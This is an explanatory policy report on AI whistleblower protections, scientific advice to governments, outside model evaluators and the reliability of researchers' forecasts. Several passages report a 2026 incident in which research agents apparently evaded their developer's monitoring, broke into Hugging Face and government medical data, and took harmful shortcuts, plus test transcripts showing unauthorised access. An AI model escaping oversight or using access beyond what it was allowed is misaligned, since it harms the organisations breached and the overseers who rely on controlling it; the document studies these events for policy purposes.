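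In California, she would first have to be a covered employee. She has a reasonable case, because securing a test network arguably helps to manage the risk of a critical safety incident. The danger is also of a kind the law covers, since the model evaded its developer's control, but its scale is probably too small. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and an incident involving one server falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. She could argue that an agent able to leave its test environment might do that much damage once it reached a hospital or a bank, but she could lose her job without legal protection if a court rejected that forecast.

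She couldn't easily rely on a breach of SB 53 instead. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If she had seen the model do that and the company had missed the deadline, she could report the missed deadline, and any other employee could do so under California's general law.

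A covered employee may use her company's anonymous channel to report a danger she believes in good faith to be catastrophic. But she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

She would be better off in New York. She has already told a supervisor, and she needs only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. The company would probably reply that a danger to its own server does not qualify, so she would have to explain how the model could hurt people. Her work would also have to fall under New York law, and many of the leading companies' researchers are in California.

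In the EU, her position would have been weak in May because the directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act only in August. Even after that, she would need to report a breach that had happened or was very likely to happen. The Act's rules for general-purpose models exclude models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so they might not cover a model under test. She would have a stronger case if the model had accessed people's personal data, because the directive also covers breaches of EU privacy law.

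The proposed federal act fits her situation best, though she could not have used it in May 2026. It would let her report that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and rebuilding the server without asking why the model went there could well be such a failure. She would have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. If the company punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court if the department failed to act, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

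Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. A warning would have been most useful in May, before the agents attacked anyone else, but the law became more helpful only as the harm grew.

### The dispute over SB 53's late changes

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency". Legislators cited the report in SB 53 but narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the changes included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, cutting the maximum penalty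 from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm.

Critics thought these changes removed much of the law's value. Winshell (2025) titled a critique *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised which employees and harms the law covers, but gave it credit for the internal reporting channel.

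Removing contractors from the law's protection weakened it most, because companies often hire them for work that uncovers dangers, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Outside firms that evaluate models aren't protected from retaliation either, so a company could stop hiring an evaluator that reported it. Limiting incidents to those that cause harm also weakened the law, because companies don't have to tell the state about many near-misses, so staff can't report a company for failing to disclose them.

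The cut in the maximum penalty matters less to whistleblowers than it seems, because that penalty applies to companies that fail to publish or report what they should, mislead the public, or break their own safety frameworks. For retaliation, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation under an older law that SB 53 left unchanged. That is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, so the main deterrent to retaliation is a lawsuit by the employee.

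Before SB 53, an AI company could make a misleading statement about its safety tests without necessarily breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. Now a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can break the law, as can ignoring the company's own safety framework, and any employee may report either to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI considers this increase in reportable issues the law's major success. It also sees an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to the staff who deal with it, because their reports are likely to be better informed. Supporters might also argue that a weaker law was better than none. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding AI safety bill in 2024, and Anthropic backed SB 53.

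Calling the protections an illusion is therefore too harsh for an employee who catches her company breaking its published rules, but closer to the truth for a contractor, or for anyone who sees a danger the rules didn't anticipate.

### The case against broad protection

Some of what AI companies keep secret should stay secret. A description of how a company trains its best model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival or a foreign government, and stolen weights would let someone run the model without the company's safeguards. A spy or a disgruntled employee could also present a leak as whistleblowing. The Right to Warn signers accepted part of this argument when they agreed to protect trade secrets.

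A safety report can contain dangerous information. Suppose an employee discovers that a series of questions makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen. Investigators need the questions to check her claim, but each person who receives them could leak them. Sending the report to the government doesn't remove the risk, because government data can also be breached, as when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data in 2026.

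This argument counts strongly against letting staff publish whatever they like, but only weakly against letting them report confidentially to an office with good security. SB 53 already exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing those reports. An employee can usually report that a company ignored a failed test without revealing how to repeat the test.

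Mistaken alarms are harder to deal with. An employee who sees one part of a system may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and investigating her report takes time away from real dangers. If reporting is easy and the company must meet a high standard of proof to justify a dismissal, a few people may file reports to protect their jobs. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting a company discipline or dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

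Managers may also respond to broad protection by telling fewer people about problems. But they have an incentive to share information too, because staff who know that the company has already reported an incident have less reason to report it themselves.

Rewards for whistleblowers encourage false tips as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that the problem depends on how often false tips succeed, not on how many people send them. If regulators often fine companies based on false tips, a company expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the rules, so it has less reason to obey them. Careful investigators prevent this by rejecting false tips, though a company would still have to answer their questions.

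Such an office would need a lot of staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, some presumably for tips from earlier years. Critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but its staff would have to judge from logs and test results whether a model had escaped control or someone had misread an ordinary fault. Most of the people best able to judge that are employed by the companies the office would investigate.

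## Advising governments and evaluating companies from outside

Researchers outside the AI companies can advise governments on what to require, or test the companies' models and report what they find. They usually risk less than whistleblowers do, because an AI company doesn't pay their salary. But they depend on governments being willing to act on their advice and companies being willing to give evaluators access.

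### How research reaches a government

Testimony is the simplest form of advice. A researcher makes a short statement to a legislative committee and answers questions, as William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, did before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. This puts the researcher's claims on the public record in an afternoon, but the committee has no duty to act on them.

A researcher who takes a temporary government post can follow an issue for months. Paul Christiano, who had led research on language model alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Governments also appoint expert panels to summarise research, and occasionally ask experts to draft rules. Officials can also have researchers test a model to get new evidence.

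The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, described an "evidence dilemma" that affects all this advice. Governments need evidence to make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they have to trust someone else's interpretation of the evidence.

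### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences, and lets decision-makers choose.

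Suppose a minister worries that a new model could help people make biological weapons. A pure scientist might have published a paper on how models learn biology. An arbiter would tell her how much the model helped novices in a laboratory test, and an advocate would urge her to ban it. A broker would compare banning the model, licensing it, restricting access to it and doing nothing.

Pielke thinks the right role depends on the dispute. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so information about its path nearly settles what to do. Information does much less to settle a dispute about abortion, because people disagree about what matters. AI policy includes both kinds of dispute. Almost nobody wants a model to help terrorists, but people who agree on every test result can still disagree about how much medical progress they would give up for a slower, safer pace.

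The UK's AI Security Institute acts as an arbiter when it reports what a model did in a test, and the 400 scientists who called for an international body in October 2026 were advocates. Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but he warns against the hidden kind, in which a scientist claims only to report the science while steering the listener towards one policy.

### The International AI Safety Report

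Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio as chair and provided the staff. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback on drafts but had no power to approve the text. Bengio and the writers decided what to include. They acted mainly as science arbiters, because they took no position on which policies governments should adopt.

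The International AI Safety Report handled disagreement among experts by describing it. The first full edition, for instance, explained that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. The interim edition of May 2024 also printed a short dissent by Ireland's adviser, Ciarán Seoighe, who thought its language too bleak.

It is harder to show what governments did with the advice. The first full edition came out in January 2025, about two weeks before a summit in Paris where governments talked more about investment than about safety. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The document's influence on other advisers is easier to trace. Bommasani and colleagues, the experts who advised California, took their definition of human-level AI from it.

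### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he described the review of candidates as independent, but all three bodies that carried it out belong to the UN. One of them, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, also coordinates the panel's staff.

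The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. It finished a preliminary report in about three months, in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, in July.

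This is very fast for a scientific panel. Each assessment cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years, partly because governments review its drafts and approve its summaries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented the bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts the argument over whether AI needed the same arrangement. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and in the choice of experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence.

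The richer countries largely got their way, and no government can edit the panel's findings. But the founding resolution left the panel to write most of its own rules, including how to select evidence and settle disagreements. Members described their first report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse on every point. The short briefs the panel publishes between annual reports get less scientific review than the reports.

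### The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on September 21, 2026, two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. The brief used both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

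According to its summary page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also makes no recommendations. Instead, it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, which on paper is the role of an honest broker.

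Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel steered its readers toward seeing misalignment. In their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforced the rules, so the agents predictably took harmful shortcuts. They conclude that the company neglected ordinary security and that governments should hold it liable instead of waiting for a technical fix to the model. They also object to treating the agents' written notes as evidence of motives, as when the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the sake of the group.

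Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the panel's language is partly fair, though the panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for behaviour. Their main charge is overstated, since the panel called neglected security the "immediate lesson" of the breach and also discussed liability. The panel doubted that liability would be enough, because a court might struggle to define reasonable care and the largest losses could exceed what any single company can pay. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about ordinary break-ins, where the victim can sue and the company can pay, than about disasters that would bankrupt the company. Still, which failure advisers emphasise affects what a government does next, even when they recommend nothing.

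### Scientists and executives at the Security Council

France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, called a meeting on frontier AI for September 23. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face.

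Two days after publishing a brief without recommendations, Bengio used *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* to call for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", whereas his panel had declined to estimate their timing. He also asked for research into AI that is safe by design, which his own non-profit, LawZero, conducts.

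Bengio was openly an issue advocate that day. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may hold opinions, but he spoke as co-chair, and the panel's members had agreed to less than he was asking for. A diplomat who heard the speech could easily have mistaken his proposals for the panel's, so a sentence distinguishing them would have helped.

The speakers agreed most about incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio, Altman and Amodei all called for an international way to report them. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, wanted developers to share complete records of their agents' actions. Like Tucker and colleagues, he objected to describing AI in human terms, and he warned against decisions based on fear.

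Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Five days later, OpenAI still described full safety cases for its own training runs as an aspiration. Altman also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, as Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

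In response, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The two countries did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents around that time. It resembles what the speakers asked for, but the governments had their own reasons to want it after break-ins over the summer.

In the UN's slower process, the panel has to present its findings at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and governments will hold consultations on which areas of AI governance to prioritise. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope of AI governance and which institutions should handle it.

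### Researchers who drafted the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but describes many of those duties in broad terms. The European Commission's AI Office therefore organised a code of practice to spell out how a company could comply. The office chose 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the four working groups that drafted the code. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce severe risks.

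Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code, but the chairs did not need their agreement or a vote. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and decided what to change. Companies that make models also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies extra influence over their own rules. The final code came out in July 2025, about two months late, and the Commission and the member states accepted it within weeks.

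Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with the code, it added the last two to the main risks it covers, so experts outside the company changed its written policy.

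Pielke's roles fit these chairs badly because the chairs did more than advise. Following their wording became the easiest way for a company to obey the law. The Commission could have rejected the code, but it had little time to write another before the AI Act's duties were due to begin in August 2025.

### From the California report to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise him on governing generative AI. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and devoted a chapter of the final version to the criticisms and the changes it had made. The reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

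Bommasani and colleagues favoured rules that would produce better evidence for later decisions, such as requiring companies to publish more about their safety tests, but they did not argue for or against any bill. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature for governments to rely on measured harms alone, so they also used simulations and the history of other industries.

State senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and in July 2025 he expanded it, citing the experts' work. Comparing the two versions shows which provisions could have come from the experts.

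| Advice from Bommasani and colleagues | What SB 53 contains | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish safety information | Published safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Strong, since Wiener added this after the report |
| Collect reports of harmful events | Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public may also report them | Strong, for the same reason |
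| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | Weak, since the bill had such protections before the experts' first draft |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect evaluators from legal action | Companies disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not hire any | Partial, since legislators removed a later audit requirement |
| Set thresholds that officials can update | Thresholds for computing power and revenue, with a yearly official review | Plausible, since the review matches the advice closely |

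The experts had the most influence on transparency and incident reporting. They also gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53, since he had vetoed a stricter bill and could now point to advice he had requested. The law adopted the least from their proposal for evaluators. It does not stop a company from suing an outside researcher who tests its model without permission.

### What external evaluators can see and publish

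METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models. OpenAI let METR test o3 for about three weeks before releasing the model in April 2025.

METR got much more access when it evaluated GPT-5 that August. It could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it applied to no other report on its website. Readers could then judge how far to trust the report, but they couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

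The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it. It can also handle sensitive findings about weapons or cyberattacks that METR might not be able to receive. But it has relied on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. Leading companies agreed in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, yet Politico reported the following April that most had not done so. The institute published pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year.

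If a company ignores a bad result, METR can refuse to work with the company again, and it can publish the result unless it has agreed not to. The institute can warn ministers. Neither organisation can block a release, and publishing may come too late to affect one. For example, the institute's report on unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra appeared after OpenAI had released the model.

An evaluator may have more effect by persuading a government. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. They criticise the order because officials imposed and withdrew it at their own discretion. A government can evidently have a model disabled, but an evaluator has no dependable way to get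 the government to act.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. An ordinary pre-release test covers a nearly finished product for a few weeks, so it would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which was caused mainly by an internal research model. An evaluator inside the company could have asked why nobody was monitoring that model.

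More access also makes rare failures easier to find. Anthropic eventually found four cases of unauthorised access in about 141,000 test transcripts. An evaluator who read 1,000 of them at random would have had roughly a 3% chance of seeing any of the four cases. For a 95% chance, she would have needed to read about 74,000, or just over half. No person could do that by hand, so she would need the company's complete records and the tools to search them.

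It is unclear whether either company has kept its promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging such commitments by a standard that includes a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. Here, that would mean naming the evaluators, giving the date they started, and counting how many of their requests for information the company refused. A company that met this standard could still withdraw the access later.

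### Dependence on the companies

An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even an honest evaluator may describe a borderline result a little more gently, knowing that the company could invite another team next time. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but the company still controls access.

The EU's code partly fixes this. Companies that sign must generally arrange independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies can less easily turn auditors away when the law requires an audit, but they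 may still choose a lenient auditor and pay its fees.

Expert panels depend on companies too, because they need the companies' data. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, then relied heavily on such evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They also wanted to know how much each donor had given. The panel named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but did not disclose amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, so that nobody can match a donor to a particular finding.

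### Moving between companies and government

Christiano could help the US government test models partly because he had worked on them at OpenAI, and Joe Benton took similar experience from Anthropic to METR. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, after the institute had agreed with the company to test its models. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job influenced her decisions. But an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to antagonise it, and the high pay at AI companies makes that reason unusually strong.

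Banning moves between AI companies and government would deprive governments of most people who understand frontier models. The usual safeguards require officials to wait before joining a company they oversaw, to withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest, and to disclose their interests. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. All members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the public could not see the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

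### Consensus that hides disagreement

When 40 experts have to agree on a text, they can usually find wording vague enough for all of them to accept. A minister who reads that a risk is "possible" can't tell whether all 40 think it unlikely, or whether half are very worried and half are unconcerned. These situations call for different policies, since a split gives her a reason to find out what the experts disagree about.

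Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that the panel decide by a two-thirds vote and record dissent, so that one or two members couldn't block a finding but their disagreement would still be visible. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to use fixed terms for how confident it is, as climate scientists do. If dissent is recorded, a politician who dislikes a finding can quote the one member who rejected it. That still seems better than letting readers assume that all 40 members agree when they don't.

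Several panels can also appear to confirm one another when the same people sit on them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, led a working group on the EU's code and reviewed California's draft. In September 2026 he co-wrote a strategy for Europe that made preparing for AI crises an urgent objective. Governments keep choosing him because he is one of the most respected scientists in the field. Each group had many other members, but when the groups reach similar conclusions, a government shouldn't count them as five independent opinions.

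## How reliable researchers' judgement about AI is

Governments and companies rely on AI researchers to judge how present systems behave, how fast AI will advance, and how it will affect society. Researchers are good at judging present systems, have a mixed record on the speed of progress, and have little training in predicting social effects. Much of the difference comes from how soon they learn of their mistakes. An engineer who misjudges a model often finds out within months, while someone who forecasts the next 20 years may never learn why the forecast went wrong.

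### How present systems behave

Researchers can test a model that already exists, and others can repeat the test. The computer scientist Dawn Song wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Sceptics can check her claim by examining the tests.

Researchers are less reliable about what a model might do outside the tests. OpenAI's staff had built the research model that broke into Hugging Face and were running it themselves, but they underestimated it, so OpenAI was not monitoring it. Researchers also understand what models do much better than how to change it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that developers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reports. Researchers' reports of what a model did in a test therefore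 deserve more trust than promises that it could never do something worse.

### What the AI Impacts surveys found

The best-known evidence on researchers' expectations comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

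A year earlier, in the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060. That date had barely changed since the 2016 survey, which gave 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, also reported 2060. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so many researchers seem to have changed their minds about how fast their own field was moving at about the same time as the public did.

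Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Individual forecasts ranged from a few years to more than a century, and the average does not show this disagreement. Surveying more researchers would make the average more precise but would not reduce the disagreement.

They disagreed just as widely about the consequences. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026),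 which compares these answers with those of AI models, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report either the median or the mean as what AI researchers think, though neither describes the views of most of them.

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Over half of these researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority, according to Alexander. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, so worry had probably grown, though perhaps not by much. The answers were about two years old when published, and the researchers gave them before seeing AI agents break into another company.

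### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues estimated in several ways how long it would take AI to match people. The results differ by decades.

| How they arrived at the estimate | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Every task: respondents named the year when the chance would reach 50% | 17 |
| Every task: respondents gave the chance for years the survey had fixed | 34 |
| Every task: both formats combined | 24 |
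| Every occupation: both formats combined | 93 |
| Respondents' own field: extrapolated from its progress during their careers | 19 |

The oddest gap is between respondents' forecasts for tasks and for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Yet respondents' forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before answering. Thinking about specific jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

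Answers about extinction have a similar problem. In the 2022 survey, as Nolan notes, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, but 10% when asked specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely to do so than all the ways combined. People often find a specific story more believable than a general category that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

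AI Impacts' 2024 reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and always showing the range of responses. Showing the range is clearly an improvement, but combining the answers is more doubtful because the average of two inconsistent forecasts may be a forecast that nobody believes.

Summaries can misrepresent the answers to even a carefully worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, although it was a prediction of what panellists would think. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

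### The people who did not reply

Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took the survey. Suppose half of those who replied, or 7.5% of everyone invited, agree with some statement. The true share for the whole group could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85% would have agreed, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. 50% is a good estimate for the whole group only if the people who replied resemble those who did not.

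Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. In an *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who feared extinction had no special reason to accept. Her team also offered payment to attract people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics can have dropped out when extinction came up.

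Her best evidence is that people who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a result that can't be attributed to worried activists.

A small, informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of those who didn't reply had stayed away because of their opinions. She thinks the real share is lower. But even if it is 10%, all of these people would have disagreed with the statement, and everyone else who didn't reply resembles those who did, the share who agree falls only from 50% to 0.075 + 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 46%. A bias of that size would hardly matter to a government. The share who agree could logically be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, which is a reason to look for evidence about the people who didn't reply, and what Grace found suggests that the true figure is much nearer the middle.

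In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make the different objection that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other worries. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

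Both surveys can be right. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about fake news because it is already happening. A person's top worry shows what they are thinking about, which may be a poor guide to what they would most want to prevent.

O'Donovan and colleagues also had a lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3%. (Their published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) They don't have Grace's evidence about people who didn't respond, so their 3% is less reliable than you might expect from the sample size.

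### Forecasts compared with events

AI researchers used to be too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. Failed predictions like this contributed to the "AI winters", periods when funding and respect for the field collapsed. Researchers were still pushing back some forecasts more recently. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks included in both surveys.

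Since then, AI milestones have mostly come sooner than researchers expected. Respondents in 2023 thought it would be 27 years before AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, and 22 years before it could prove publishable theorems, according to VentureBeat. Researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

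The forecast gave a 50% chance of success within 27 years, so an earlier success does not by itself refute it. If the chance had been the same every year, the probability of success within the first three years would have been 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%, and events that unlikely happen fairly often. But the theorems also arrived about two decades early, and if the researchers had merely been unlucky, their forecasts would have been too early about as often as too late.

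In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that compared specialists with what it calls superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts about politics and economics. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists' estimate was less wrong, so knowing the field seems to have helped, but both groups thought the event very unlikely.

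The same groups also differed about extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI specialists. The specialists' better result on the mathematics contest isn't enough reason to prefer their estimate, because whether AI kills everyone also depends on what governments do, how companies behave and how easily people can recover from an accident, none of which the contest tested. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the round held in April and May 2026. Over time, a panel like this should show whose forecasts deserve more weight, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

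Some researchers know that they repeatedly underestimate how fast AI will progress. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress keeps surprising her, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Someone who expects to be surprised in the same direction next year should revise their forecast now. Experts have been revising theirs, and in November 2026 *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. They may be right, or they may be overcorrecting after several years of underestimating progress.

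### Effects on society, and what the public thinks

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than radiologists did. AI did become good at reading many scans, but in 2025 American hospitals were still training large numbers of radiologists. Hinton later said he had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, and hospitals change slowly. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but predicting what would happen to radiologists also required knowing how hospitals work.

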